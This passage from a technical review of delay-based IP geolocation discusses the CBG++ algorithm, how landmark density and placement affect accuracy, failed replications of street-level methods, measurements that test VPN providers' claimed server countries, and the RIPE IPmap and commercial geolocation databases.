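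Even with the speed limits applied, Weinberg and colleagues found that a small fraction of bestline estimates were shorter than the known distances between landmarks. Some baseline estimates were also too short at very small distances, so the second step looks for the largest consistent set of baseline discs instead of requiring them all to overlap.

### A fourth landmark in the example

In the earlier example, three landmarks were at (0, 0), (800, 0) and (400, 700), and the target was at (400, 200). The first two landmarks had correct limits of 500 km. Congestion had raised the slope of the third landmark's bestline from 0.015 to 0.022, which cut its limit from 550 to 375 km, so the three discs had no common area. The first step of CBG++ would not have prevented this, because a slope of 0.022 is within the permitted range.

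Each pair of these discs overlaps, but all three share no common point, so there are three largest consistent sets of two discs each. Nothing in the algorithm favors the correct pair. A fourth landmark at (400, −500) can break the tie. It is 700 km from the target and measures a delay of 13.25 ms, which its correct bestline converts to a limit of 750 km. Its disc reaches 250 km north, while the faulty disc begins at 325 km north, so the two can't both contain the target.

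All four baseline discs share a large area, and all four bestline discs overlap it, so the third step removes nothing. In the fourth step, the discs of the first, second and fourth landmarks form the only consistent set of three, so CBG++ drops the faulty disc. It reports a region of about 80,000 km², whose centre is about 200 km from the target. The region contains the target again, but it is about six times as large as the 12,900 km² region that the original three landmarks gave with correct calibration.

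The silent miss is harder to repair. With a slope of 0.020, the third limit was 412 km, and the first three discs overlapped in a sliver of 114 km² that did not contain the target. These three discs don't conflict, so CBG++ returns the same sliver. Adding the fourth landmark reveals an error, because its disc ends 38 km short of the faulty one. But two sets of three discs are now consistent, the original three and the set that replaces the faulty disc with the fourth landmark's, which leads to the target. Weinberg and colleagues give no rule for a tie. A fifth landmark at (400, −300) with a correct limit of 550 km would break it, because its disc also conflicts with the faulty one.

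| Third slope | Landmarks | 2004 method | CBG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | three | 114 km², misses the target | 114 km², misses the target |
| 0.020 | four | no answer | tie between a wrong region and a correct one |
| 0.020 | five | no answer | 80,000 km², contains the target |
| 0.022 | three | no answer | tie between three pairs |
| 0.022 | four | no answer | 80,000 km², contains the target |

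The last two steps work like a majority vote among the landmarks, which is reliable if errors are rare and unrelated. If a target has an unusually fast connection, many discs can be too small at once, and the area shared by the largest consistent set may exclude the target. CBG++ could give an answer for most of the 2026 scanner addresses whose discs had no common area, but nobody knows how often it would be right.

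### The retest

Weinberg and colleagues ran CBG++ on the measurements from the 190 computers, and the region it produced for each computer contained the reported location. This is also some evidence that the participants, who were paid strangers, didn't give false locations or use a VPN, although a few false answers could have gone unnoticed if the regions were large enough.

The retest is weaker evidence than a score of 100% suggests, because the researchers developed CBG++ to remove the misses they had seen on these same computers. Even on 190 new computers, a perfect score would have been compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6%. The researchers also didn't report the areas of the CBG++ regions in this test, so readers can't tell how much the regions grew to achieve the extra coverage.

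Their later VPN measurements suggest that CBG++ can predict a region that excludes a server's true location. Twenty servers shared a company, a network and a block of addresses, and were almost certainly in one data centre, but the 20 regions predicted for them had no point in common. If the servers were all in one place, at least one of the regions did not contain it. The researchers had to time these servers indirectly, through the VPN connection, which may have added errors.

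## Replications and the effect of landmark density

Refining the delay–distance model did little for targets far from any landmark, so an alternative was to use many more landmarks in the hope that one would be close to each target. Two papers used this approach in 2011 and 2012. One reported errors of less than a kilometre, and the other assigned locations to a third of the public internet. In 2023, researchers rebuilt both methods and could not reproduce either result.

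### Web servers as landmarks

Wang, Burgener and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Street-Level Client-Independent IP Geolocation*, used existing web servers as landmarks, so nobody had to install new ones. Many businesses and universities hosted their websites in their own buildings and gave their street address on the site. The system collected these addresses automatically and then checked them.

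The method has three stages:

1. A procedure much like the 2004 method gives a first region.
2. Web servers inside that region supply further distance limits, which shrink it.
3. Among the web servers in the smaller region, the method picks the one closest to the target by delay and reports its address.

The last stage is a form of shortest ping with a very dense set of landmarks.

A single router can add as much delay as 5 to 25 km of distance, so no formula for converting delay into distance could be precise enough to identify a street. Wang and colleagues compared delays instead. Messages from far away to two machines in the same district usually share most of their route, so detours and queues affect both delays about equally. The difference between the delays can then show which machine is nearer, even if neither delay gives an accurate distance.

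They reported a median error of 690 metres and described their system as 50 times more accurate than the best earlier one. Fifty times 690 metres is 34.5 km, almost exactly Octant's median error on PlanetLab, so they probably compared the two on machines of that kind. Such machines would have suited the method very well, because a university with its own web server on campus gave it a landmark a few buildings from the target. A server in a rented data centre would have been much harder to place.

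### Ten landmarks out of 400

Hu, Heidemann and Pradkin wanted to locate every public address that answers pings (*Towards Geolocation of Millions of IP Addresses*, 2012). There were about 3.7 billion allocated addresses, and pinging each one ten times from 500 landmarks would have produced 18 trillion results, or more than 400 terabytes of data. The pings could also alarm the targets' owners. Ten pings from each of 500 machines carry no more data than about ten seconds of a video call, but they can look like an attack when they arrive at every address in a small network. Early measurements for the project drew three complaints.

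The researchers therefore tested how few landmarks they could use. They had 400 PlanetLab machines as landmarks and 25 universities around the world as targets, and tried 10,000 random landmark subsets of each size. With five landmarks and shortest ping, the median error was less than 42 km for the best subset and more than 4,000 km for the worst. The best subset of 50 landmarks was only slightly more accurate, with a median error of 30 km, and using all 400 reduced the error to 12 km.

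The subsets that gave accurate locations had a landmark near the target. For a computer at New York University, Hu and colleagues drew 800 random sets of ten landmarks and compared each set's lowest RTT with its location error. The correlation was 0.88 for shortest ping and 0.71 for the 2004 method, whose errors varied much more once the lowest RTT exceeded 25 ms.

With random subsets, the median error was small and stable above about 60 landmarks, whereas in the 2004 tests it levelled off at about 30. The median error can stop falling while isolated targets are still badly placed, so the plateau is a poor guide to how many landmarks those targets need. Suppose ten of the 400 landmarks are near a target. A random set of ten landmarks includes at least one of them 23% of the time, and a random set of 60 does so 81% of the time. If only one landmark is near the target, a random set of 60 includes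 it just 15% of the time.

Hu and colleagues used neighbouring addresses to find landmarks close to an address whose location was unknown. They divided the internet into blocks of 256 consecutive addresses and assumed that all the addresses in a block were usually in the same place.

1. From past surveys, they chose three addresses in each block that were likely to answer.
2. All the landmarks pinged these three representatives, ten times each.
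3. The ten landmarks with the lowest RTTs pinged every address in the block.
4. Shortest ping or the 2004 method turned the results into a location. Both used the second-lowest RTT, in case the lowest was faulty.

The researchers tested the procedure on 18 blocks in known places, each with about 100 addresses that answered.

| Median error | All 400 landmarks | Ten selected landmarks |
|---|---|---|
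| Shortest ping | 105 km | 105 km |
| 2004 method | 208 km | 231 km |

The result for shortest ping is expected, because that method uses only the nearest landmark, which the procedure is designed to find. The 11% increase for the 2004 method suggests that the 390 discarded landmarks contributed a little.

The test also had fewer independent targets than its roughly 1,800 addresses suggest. If each block was in one place, there were only 18. The paper cites a list of a French provider's broadband equipment for their locations, so all 18 blocks may have been in France. The 12 km error for the universities was probably too favourable, because 13 of the 25 hosted PlanetLab machines themselves. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their accuracy was likely to be optimistic for the internet in general.

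By August 2012 they had processed about 35% of the allocated address space, which they estimated to contain about 85% of the addresses that this kind of measurement can locate. These are shares of addresses that received a location, whether or not the location was right.

### The replication of 2023

In *Replication*, Darwich, Rimlinger and colleagues (2023) rebuilt both methods on public measurement infrastructure. After almost twenty years of research, there was still no public location dataset that was accurate, complete, up to date and explainable. They argued that a central reason was the impressive published results, because researchers have little incentive to work on a problem that the literature describes as solved.

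Vermeulen and four co-authors could not obtain street-level accuracy with the 2011 method or locate millions of addresses with the 2012 method. They published all their code and data, so other researchers can check whether mistakes in reconstructing the methods caused the failures. Vermeulen says this release won an award at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference.

One reason the larger scale was out of reach is that the landmarks were too slow. Hu and colleagues ran their own software on PlanetLab and sent 200 pings a second from each machine while selecting landmarks. A RIPE Atlas probe can send only a few a second, according to Cho and colleagues, who cite the replication. The address space that Hu and colleagues had processed by August 2012 contains about 5.1 million blocks. With three representatives per block and ten pings to each, every landmark would have to send 153 million pings,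 which takes nine days at 200 a second and almost a year at five a second. Adding landmarks doesn't reduce the time, because each one has to ping every representative before anyone knows which landmarks are close.

The procedure also assumes that addresses in the same block of 256 are near one another. According to Cho and colleagues, the replication and another paper from 2023 both found that this is no longer reliably true. If a block's three representatives were in Paris and another of its addresses was in Singapore, the procedure would assign ten landmarks near Paris to the whole block, and shortest ping would place the Singapore machine in France. The 2004 method would be less misleading, because all ten discs would be enormous and the uncertainty would be clear from the size of the region.

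Even a single address can correspond to several places. *Lost in the Prefix* uses connection tests that a UNICEF project collected from schools, and the same address sometimes appeared at more than one school. The schools probably shared equipment that sends many users' traffic out under one address, or used the same VPN.

Changes in web hosting probably explain much of the failure to reach street-level accuracy. The 2011 method relies on organisations hosting their websites on their own premises, and in 2012 Hu and colleagues mentioned the growing use of remote hosting. A bakery's website may now run on a cloud company's machine in another country, even though the site lists the bakery's address. A careful check can reject this server as a landmark, but few landmarks remain if most local websites are hosted this way.

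The replication did support the idea behind the 2012 method. Darwich and colleagues found that a few landmarks near a target are enough to locate it to within tens of kilometres. This is dozens of times coarser than 690 metres, and precise enough to identify a metropolitan area but not a building.

### Distance and direction

Landmarks close to the target have so much influence because the feasible region lies inside every disc, so it can't be larger than the smallest one. Typical internet delays give distance limits about 2.1 times the true distance. At that ratio, a landmark 50 km from the target gives a disc with a radius of 105 km, while one 1,000 km away gives a radius of 2,100 km.

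The benefit of extra landmarks shrinks as their number grows. If *N* landmarks are scattered at random over an area *A*, the average distance from a random point to the nearest landmark is about

½ √(*A*/*N*).

Halving this distance takes four times as many landmarks. For an area of 8 million km², roughly that of the continental United States, it falls from 141 km with 100 landmarks to 71 km with 400.

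The present network covers the continents unequally. Of the 780 RIPE Atlas anchors that Cho and colleagues used in December 2022, 438 were in Europe, which has an area of about 10 million km², and 18 were in Africa, which has an area of about 30 million km². By the same formula, the average distance to the nearest anchor would be about 76 km in Europe and 645 km in Africa. These figures are rough because anchors and targets both tend to be in cities, but the difference is far too large for this clustering to explain.

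Direction matters because each disc limits the target's location mainly on the side facing away from its landmark. Suppose the nearest landmark is 50 km west of the target and has a limit of 105 km. Its disc extends 55 km east of the target but 155 km west of it. A second landmark therefore helps most if it is east of the target, because its disc can then cut off the western side.

| Second landmark | Its distance limit | Share of the first disc it removes |
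|---|---|---|
| 100 km west of the target | 210 km | none |
| 500 km west of the target | 550 km | less than 1% |
| 500 km east of the target | 550 km | 52% |

The landmark 100 km away is much closer than the other two, but it does not narrow the possible area because its disc contains the first disc. The two distant landmarks have equally tight limits, but only the eastern one narrows the area substantially.

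A distant landmark also needs an unusually direct path to change the region. If the eastern landmark had a typical limit of 1,050 km, its disc would contain all of the first disc too. In general, a disc of radius *R* changes a circular region of radius *r* only if *R* is less than *D* + *r*, where *D* is the distance between their centres. For most distant landmarks, *R* is much larger than *D* + *r*.

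Weinberg and colleagues saw this pattern in their 2018 measurements. Most of the measurements left the final region unchanged, but a distant landmark in the right direction could still shrink it. It is hard to predict which distant landmarks will help, because that depends on the network route as well as the landmark's location. This may be why the 2004 method had slightly larger errors with the ten closest landmarks than with all 400.

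### Choosing landmarks for a target in an unknown place

Using only nearby landmarks requires knowing roughly where the target is. Weinberg and colleagues used a two-phase procedure that first narrows the search to a continent. RIPE IPmap, a location service for internet infrastructure, starts from the area that the target's network serves. The method in TinyG, the other 2023 paper that found scattered blocks, adds landmarks incrementally. According to Cho and colleagues, it pings the target from one randomly chosen landmark, estimates where the target might be, and then adds the landmarks that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

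These procedures choose landmarks for one target at a time. Cho and colleagues instead asked how small a fixed set of landmarks could be and still test a whole group of targets around the world. They tested whether each of 559 VPN servers could be in the country its operator claimed. They rejected a claim if any landmark's ping would have had to travel faster than 153 km per millisecond to reach the nearest border of that country and return. They then compared the results from smaller sets of landmarks with those from all 780 anchors.

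On average, random sets of 14 landmarks reproduced 90% of the verdicts, sets of 50 reproduced 95%, and sets of 180 reproduced 97.5%. A random set reproduced all the verdicts only when it included every anchor.

Every disagreement was a claim that the full set of landmarks had refuted and the smaller set accepted, because removing a landmark can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. At 90% agreement, about 56 of the 559 servers went undetected, and at 97.5% about 14 did. A verifier would care most about those last few servers, and detecting them requires particular landmarks.

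Cho and colleagues therefore tried to make the landmark sets more varied by spreading landmarks across networks, cities, countries or continents, choosing landmarks far apart, or combining these rules.

| How they chose the landmarks | Number needed to match all 780 |
|---|---|
| At random | 780 |
| Evenly across cities | 683 |
| Evenly across networks | 605 |
| Far apart on the map | 590 |
| Far apart by RTT | 547 |
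| Across networks, then far apart on the map | 410 |
| Across countries, then far apart on the map | 384 |
| 100 at random, then across networks and far apart on the map | 280 |

Spreading landmarks across networks made little difference by itself. The 780 anchors belonged to 534 networks, so a random selection was already varied. Nosyk and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that about 98% of the IPv4 address blocks containing an anchor had only one.

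For most set sizes, choosing landmarks that are far apart by RTT worked worse than choosing ones that are far apart on the map, even though RTT reflects the routes that messages take. Cho and colleagues point out that a landmark with a slow connection has a long RTT to everything, so choosing by RTT favours landmarks that are of little use for locating anything. Choosing by map distance is more likely to add a landmark near targets that had none.

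The best method used 280 landmarks, or 36% of the anchors (the paper's abstract gives 32%). With three pings per measurement, this cut the total number of pings from 1,308,060 to 469,560. The result is fragile because the researchers tested only one set of each size for each combined method, and the best method was not significantly better than random selection until it suddenly reached full agreement. They warn that another random draw could leave out an important landmark. The method that needed 384 landmarks has no random first stage, so it is the safer choice for repeated checks.

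The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because nobody had independent records of where the 559 servers were. It shows when a smaller set of anchors gives the same answers as the full set, including any wrong ones. Even the full set was sparse in some regions, with only 18 anchors in Africa, where operators claimed 103 of the servers were located. According to earlier work that Cho and colleagues cite, adding the more numerous RIPE Atlas probes improves precision in Africa and South America, but they left probes out because volunteers can move them without notice.

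### Landmark selection since 2025

Vermeulen and others have since looked for a better alternative to the neighbouring addresses that Hu and colleagues relied on. *GeoResolver* (2025) uses DNS redirection, in which large websites answer requests for their address differently in different places so that each user reaches a nearby server. If a website directs users at two addresses to the same servers, the addresses are probably close together, and landmarks near one should suit the other. The method located 94% of the targets that the full set of landmarks could place in the right metropolitan area, using 4.3% of the measurements that a leading earlier technique needed.

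A small, fixed set of landmarks can be enough for coarse questions. Beverly and colleagues selected ten landmarks in each registry's region to check whether address blocks were on the continent where they were registered. They would have preferred landmarks in the country of registration, since a landmark's influence depends on how close it is to the target, but a region thousands of kilometres wide can still show which continent an address block is on.

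*Where's Waldo Library?* (2026) reverses the usual problem by starting from a public library's known location and looking for its IP address among many candidates. The method uses landmarks within 40 km of the library, or more distant probes if there are none. It also uses landmarks at least 100 km away to eliminate candidates. For example, if a landmark 300 km from the library gets a reply from a candidate in 1 ms, the candidate is within 100 km of the landmark and therefore at least 200 km from the library. The distant landmark can rule out this candidate because the two are close together.

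Researchers can also reach a very large scale by reusing existing measurements. Marques and Gasser collected more than 2.6 billion public RIPE Atlas results from the first half of 2026, covering over five million addresses. This avoids the slow probes and the complaints, but the landmarks for each address are just those that happened to measure it, not ones chosen for distance or direction. Landmark placement matters less for their test of commercial databases, because one well-placed landmark can be enough to refute an entry.

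These methods are still difficult to compare because each paper uses its own targets and landmarks. The organisers of a workshop held in Karlsruhe in October 2026 argue in ACM SIGCOMM's *NewGeo* (2026) that the field has lacked a dedicated place to compare methods and develop shared benchmarks. A useful benchmark would report results separately by distance to the nearest landmark, since an average over targets that are mostly near landmarks can make almost any method look accurate.

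## Checking where VPN servers and routers really are

VPN companies compete on how many countries they offer, and they give customers no proof of where their servers are. Weinberg and colleagues began to doubt the advertised locations while trying to use VPNs to study censorship. They connected through servers supposedly in a country known for censoring the internet, but couldn't reproduce what volunteers there had reported. They then tested 2,269 server addresses belonging to seven companies, which together claimed locations in 222 countries and territories. One company advertised servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and its list included North Korea and Vatican City.

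Checking a claimed location takes less precision than finding an unknown one. For example, even an estimated region that covers both Canada and the United States is enough to refute a claim that a server is in North Korea.

### Timing a server that ignores pings

About 90% of the servers ignored pings, and the researchers couldn't run their own software on them. They could only send traffic through each server, as a customer would. From a computer in Frankfurt, they opened connections through the VPN to the landmarks and timed them. Each measured time was the sum of two round trips, one between Frankfurt and the VPN server and one between the server and the landmark. Only the second helps to locate the server, so they had to subtract the first.

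To estimate that share, they had the Frankfurt computer ping itself through the VPN. The ping travels to the server and back to Frankfurt, and the reply makes the same journey, so the whole exchange takes slightly more than twice as long as a direct ping to the server would. The formula is

*A* = *B* − *ηC*

where *B* is the time measured through the server to the landmark, *C* is the time of the self-ping, and *A* is the RTT between the server and the landmark. The researchers estimated *η* from the servers that did answer direct pings, and got 0.49.

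Suppose the client is in Frankfurt, the VPN server is in Lyon and the landmark is in Manchester, about 1,000 km from Lyon. The client's connection to the landmark through the server takes 33 ms, and its ping to itself through the server takes 24.5 ms. The round trip between Frankfurt and Lyon accounts for 0.49 × 24.5 = 12 ms, which leaves 21 ms for the round trip between Lyon and Manchester. The fibre rule of 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time then puts the server within 2,100 km of Manchester.

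In an ordinary ping, extra delay can only make the distance limit larger. Subtracting the self-ping removes this safeguard, because extra delay in the self-ping makes the limit smaller. If a queue adds 25 ms to the self-ping but not to the connection through the server, the formula subtracts 24.3 ms and leaves only 8.7 ms. The limit falls to 870 km, and the disc no longer contains Lyon. Repeating the self-ping and keeping the smallest time reduces this risk.

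Location estimates for distant servers are also sensitive to the exact value of *η*. If the self-ping takes 500 ms, using 0.50 instead of 0.49 changes the result by 5 ms, or 500 km of distance. The estimate of *η* very closely fitted the servers that answered pings, but only about a tenth of all the servers did. Weinberg and colleagues planned to set up their own VPN servers in known places to measure how much error the indirect method adds.

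A VPN company could also interfere with the timing, because its server relays every message. It could delay some messages, and it could forge early replies to others, which would make the distance limits too small. In 2018, the researchers saw no reason for companies to do this, but they expected that routine location checks might create one.

### Three verdicts

None of the companies gave exact locations. Some named a city, but not always consistently. For example, one configuration file for New York City directed customers to a server with "chicago" in its name. Weinberg and colleagues therefore checked only the country, comparing the region CBG++ computed for each server with the country the company claimed.

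| Verdict | Where the region lies | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | entirely inside the claimed country | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | partly in the claimed country and partly in others | 642 | 28% |
| False | entirely outside the claimed country | 638 | 28% |

The paper's abstract rounds both 28% figures up to a third. For 401 of the 638 false claims, the server was not on the claimed continent. Errors of a few hundred kilometres can't explain many of these, but they could explain some of the other 237, where the claimed country may be next to the region.

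False claims were much more common for unusual locations. The ten countries with the most advertised servers accounted for 84% of the claims judged credible but only 11% of those judged false. Most of the servers with false locations were actually in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany, the Czech Republic and the United States. Weinberg told Carnegie Mellon University that providers probably did this to save money, since running many servers in one place is cheaper than running one in each of many places.

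### Resolving uncertain cases

The regions alone left 995 servers uncertain. The researchers resolved 353 of these using other information, and the counts in the table include those results.

One source was a list of known data centres that the University of Wisconsin maintains. The region estimated for one server covered parts of Chile and Argentina, but every listed data centre inside it was in Chile, so the researchers placed the server there. This inference is reasonable for a commercial server, but it could be wrong if the list is missing a data centre.

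The researchers also looked at who ran the network. Twenty of the servers shared a company, a network and a block of addresses, so they were almost certainly in one data centre. Some of the regions estimated for them included data centres in both Canada and the United States, but every region covered part of Canada, so the researchers assigned all 20 to Canada.

Together, these methods resolved 55% of cases where a region spanned more than one continent, but only 23% of cases where it spanned several countries on the same continent. Neighbouring countries are harder to tell apart because each usually has data centres.

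### Twenty regions with nothing in common

The regions for the 20 servers assigned to Canada had no point in common, so either the servers were in different places or at least one region was wrong. The servers could have been in different places, because addresses in the same block are no longer reliably close together, but they also shared an owner and a network, which makes that less likely.

The measurement procedure chose landmarks at random for each server, so some variation was expected. However, the size of a region did not correlate with the distance to its nearest landmark, although regions based on nearby landmarks should have been smaller. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that some landmarks had more congestion or longer detours than others.

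This was one of the few checks available, because nobody outside the companies knew where most of the servers were. The researchers sent their results to all seven companies and asked for an explanation, but all declined to respond. They therefore couldn't determine how many of the 638 claimed locations judged false in the study were actually correct. The earlier test on the computers of 40 volunteers and 150 paid participants doesn't provide that number either, because it didn't involve the subtraction and the researchers had developed CBG++ on the same computers.

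The researchers were also trying out a more direct check, measuring the RTT between pairs of VPN servers. Some servers supposedly in different countries were less than 5 ms apart. The researchers took this as near-proof that the servers were on the same local network, but by the fibre rule they could have been up to 500 km apart. The measurement can therefore refute a claim that one server is in Germany and the other in Brazil, but not a claim that they are in Germany and Poland.

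### ICLab's speed test

ICLab, a project that monitors internet censorship, had already tested VPN servers with a simpler method that draws no regions. The method rejects a server's claimed country if any packet would have had to travel faster than 153 km per millisecond to get there and back in the measured time. Cho and colleagues later applied the same rule.

For example, suppose the nearest border of the claimed country is 2,000 km from a landmark, and the server's reply arrives after 22 ms. If the claim were true, the round trip would be at least 4,000 km, which requires a speed of at least 182 km per millisecond. This is physically possible, since light in fibre travels at 200 km per millisecond. The test still rejects the claim because it assumes that real routes are never that direct.

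The test can refute a claim, but a pass means only that no landmark's measurement contradicted it. A server in Belgium could pass as Dutch, French or German if no landmark is close enough to rule those countries out. The test is also vulnerable to a single bad measurement, whereas CBG++ can discard a disc that conflicts with the others.

Weinberg and colleagues compared their results with ICLab's and with five commercial databases. The table shows the lowest and highest share of claims that each source supported across the seven companies.

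| Source | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| CBG++, counting uncertain claims as true | 42% | 94% |
| CBG++, counting uncertain claims as false | 27% | 64% |
| ICLab's test | 23% | 43% |
| IPinfo | 39% | 100% |
| IP2Location | 47% | 97% |
| MaxMind | 82% | 100% |
| Eureka | 82% | 100% |
| DB-IP | 86% | 99% |

When uncertain claims counted as false, CBG++ and ICLab's test were within ten percentage points of each other for four of the seven companies. Where they disagreed about a server, CBG++ almost always placed it near a national border, where a small error in either method can change the result. The agreement is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because both methods infer distance from delay, and a forged reply or a subtraction error could cause errors in both.

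The databases agreed with the companies' claims much more often than CBG++ did. For one company, MaxMind supported 99% of the claims, while CBG++ could support at most 42%. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that VPN companies had influenced the databases, for instance through the location codes in router names, but had no hard evidence. They noticed that the databases' disagreements with the companies followed no geographic pattern, which would make sense if a database first guessed a new server's location from registry records and later adopted the company's claim.

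### IPinfo's analysis of 20 VPN companies

In 2018, IPinfo's database supported at least 93% of the claims of five of the seven companies. IPinfo has since built its own measuring network and now uses VPNs to show the flaws in databases that rely on declarations. In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, updated in April 2026, Dowling, Martins and Donnini examined more than 150,000 addresses from which the traffic of 20 VPN companies enters the public internet. For 17 of the companies, at least some traffic came out in a different country from the one advertised. The exceptions were Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe.

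The strongest evidence comes from very short delays. Five companies offered a location in the Bahamas, and all five example servers answered a landmark in Miami or New York in 0.15 to 0.42 ms. A reply in 0.42 ms means the server is within 42 km of the landmark, and even Bimini, the part of the Bahamas closest to Florida, is about 80 km from Miami. Two companies offered Mogadishu, in Somalia. One of their servers was within 33 km of a landmark in Nice and the other within 37 km of one in London. These conclusions depend only on the timing and the landmark's location being right and the address belonging to a single machine, so they need no calibration.

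Dowling and colleagues list 57% of the countries claimed by ExpressVPN and CyberGhost as "virtual or unmeasurable", which combines locations they found to be elsewhere with locations they couldn't measure. They also count 97 countries in which at least one company had only such locations. In 38 countries, they never observed a real exit for any company they tested. Their closing advice overstates this by describing all 97 as existing only as claims.

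IPinfo also looked at 736 addresses where its measurements disagreed with other databases about the country. The median distance between the measured and database locations was about 3,100 km, and about 90% of the addresses had answered a landmark in the measured country in less than 1 ms. IPinfo sells a competing database and chose the comparison, so this isn't a neutral estimate of how often its rivals are wrong, but the sub-millisecond replies are still hard to dispute.

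Some companies label their virtual locations as virtual, so the practice isn't necessarily deceptive. A customer who wants to watch another country's television may need only an IP address that databases place there. A server outside the country may even be safer for a customer who worries that the local police could seize it. The problem is greater when a company hides that a server is elsewhere and a journalist, bank or regulator relies on the advertised location.

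### RIPE IPmap and the value of no answer

Routers raise a different problem, since their operators usually have little reason to lie about them but commercial databases have little reason to locate them well. Most of those databases' customers want to know where people are. RIPE IPmap is a public service for locating routers and other infrastructure. Its "single-radius" method, which dates from 2017, is a version of shortest ping that reports a city. Du, Candela and colleagues (2020), in *RIPE IPmap Active Geolocation*, describe how it works:

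1. The service identifies the network that the target belongs to. It selects up to 500 RIPE Atlas probes in that network, in neighbouring networks and in cities where the network has equipment.
2. The probes ping the target, and the service discards every RTT above 10 ms.
3. It takes the probe with the lowest remaining RTT and draws a disc around it using the fibre rule.
4. It lists up to 100 cities inside the disc, starting with those nearest the probe. It ranks them by distance, population and the amount of network infrastructure they have, and reports the highest-ranked city.

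The ranking gives distance more weight when the reply is faster. The weight is 10 minus the RTT in milliseconds, so it is 9 for a reply in 1 ms and 1 for a reply in 9 ms.

The service gives no location if the target doesn't answer or no probe gets a reply within 10 ms. This rule makes the service unsuitable for most of the VPN servers in the 2018 study, but it prevents guesses based on distant landmarks.

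Du and colleagues tested the method on 968 addresses in 84 countries. It gave an answer for 870 of them, and 80.3% of the answers were within 40 km of the true location, which they counted as correct to city level. If the 98 missing answers counted as failures, the score would be about 72%. They compared the errors with those of two databases:

| | Median error | 75th percentile | 95th percentile |
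|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE IPmap | 6 km | 26 km | 344 km |
| NetAcuity | 10 km | 80 km | 2,867 km |
| MaxMind (free version) | 17 km | 278 km | 2,886 km |

The median errors are close, but the databases' worst errors are far larger than IPmap's. A database has to give a location for every address, while IPmap can locate an address only when a probe is within 1,000 km.

The test addresses were probably easier to locate than average. They belonged to machines in three measurement networks or to routers very close to such machines, and many of the organisations hosting this equipment are likely to be near RIPE Atlas probes. The method did better in Asia (97.6%) than in Europe (73.3%), but the Asian addresses were in only 34 cities, most well connected, while the European ones were in 178. For addresses in the largest carriers' networks, only 55.8% of answers were correct to city level. Those networks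 span many countries, so a probe in the same network may still be far from the target.

Du and colleagues used IPmap to try to locate 26,559 addresses on links between networks. Only 16,245 of them responded to any ping, and IPmap located 12,319 of those, or 75.8%. Accepting only replies within 5 ms would have reduced this share to 51.1%, and a 2 ms limit to 24.1%. With the 2 ms limit, about 95% of the locations in the accuracy test were within 40 km of the true location. A stricter limit therefore gives fewer but more accurate locations, and a verifier who wants to avoid false accusations should choose accuracy.

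One of the errors shows why. A router in Budapest had two addresses, and the service placed one of them in Vienna. The fastest probe was in Vienna, with an RTT of 7.86 ms, so the disc had a radius of 786 km and easily included Budapest. But at least 100 cities were closer to Vienna than Budapest was, so the service left Budapest out of its ranking and chose Vienna, which had the most people. The mistake came from reducing a region about a fifth the size of Europe to one city, not from the measurement. A rule that checked only whether Budapest was inside the disc would have accepted the true location.

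### Database errors on ordinary addresses

VPN servers are hard to locate from geolocation databases because their owners may profit from a wrong entry. *Lost in the Prefix*, from May 2026, tested four of these databases (MaxMind's free version, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP) on ordinary connections. It compared the locations they gave with those of RIPE Atlas probes and of schools that took part in UNICEF's connection tests. The 37,302 observations covered 175 countries.

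All four databases put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. Within countries, their accuracy depended heavily on the type of connection and the continent.

| | Range across the four databases |
|---|---|
| Median error, fixed networks | 3–16 km |
| Median error, mobile networks | 179–207 km |
| Errors above 100 km, Europe | 9–20% |
| Errors above 100 km, Asia | 53–61% |
| Errors above 100 km, Africa | 66–72% |

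Databases cause a large part of the problem by assigning one location to a whole range of addresses. In mobile networks, about 70% of the ranges with at least two observations contained machines more than 100 km apart, so no single location could have been right for all the machines in such a range. Switching databases wouldn't help much, because all four had similar errors on mobile networks.

Some of the mobile error may come from how the traffic was routed. The study measured the distance to the school, but a mobile operator may send the school's traffic onto the public internet through equipment in another city. A database that correctly located that equipment would still have scored badly. Delay measurements would have the same problem, since they locate whatever machine replies.

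MaxMind also publishes an accuracy radius for each entry. The true location was outside that radius for 51% of the observations, and for a tenth of them the error was at least ten times the radius. A user who treated the radius as a firm limit would reject many true locations.

The low rate of wrong countries doesn't make the databases reliable for checking VPN companies. A database that accepts operators' declarations will usually be right about the country because most operators are honest, but it will also repeat the false declarations of the few that aren't. Its average accuracy therefore shows very little about how well it detects false ones.

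### What counts as ground truth

The Internet Architecture Board held a workshop on geolocation in December 2025. *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026) records participants' views without trying to validate them or establish a consensus. Participants warned that databases can agree and still be wrong, and that geolocation is too error-prone and too hard to validate to be relied on for security. They also said that geofeeds don't specify whether a location refers to the user, the point where traffic leaves a network, the equipment, or the country whose laws apply, among other possibilities. Two databases can therefore list different locations for the same address and both be correct.

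Stale records cause further errors. When an organisation in Asia sells a block of addresses to one in Europe, some databases may still list the block in Asia for weeks or months. APNIC also reports on workshop research that compared geofeeds with traceroutes and found anomalous locations for about 5% of addresses. Most of these were probably routers, because 55% of the traceroutes contained at least one anomaly.

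Network operators were meanwhile arguing with IPinfo on the mailing list of NANOG, a North American operators' group. In *IPinfo Geolocation Advice Needed*, Blackford complained that the company was overriding a correct geofeed. Blackford suspected that IPinfo pinged the hub end of a link and ignored the customer's end, which was usually two or three states away. If so, IPinfo would have correctly located the machine that answered, but not the customer. In October 2025 IPinfo, posting as devrel.ipinfo (2025), acknowledged a couple of issues that its engineers would fix, but said it would not significantly change its approach of verifying locations by active measurement.

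The argument grew in February 2026, after IPinfo gave a talk on the accuracy and abuse of geofeeds at a NANOG meeting. According to the news site btw.media, critics questioned the lack of independent ground truth, how delay was converted into distance, and the sample's coverage. NANOG had selected the talk and published the slides, but there is no record that it reproduced the measurements.

The critics had a strong argument that IPinfo's evaluation was circular. IPinfo reported that 92% of geofeeds were accurate at the country level, but it judged them by its own measurements. The figure therefore shows how often the geofeeds and the measurements agreed, and either could be wrong. It would measure the accuracy of geofeeds only if the measurements were always right, which it can't establish.

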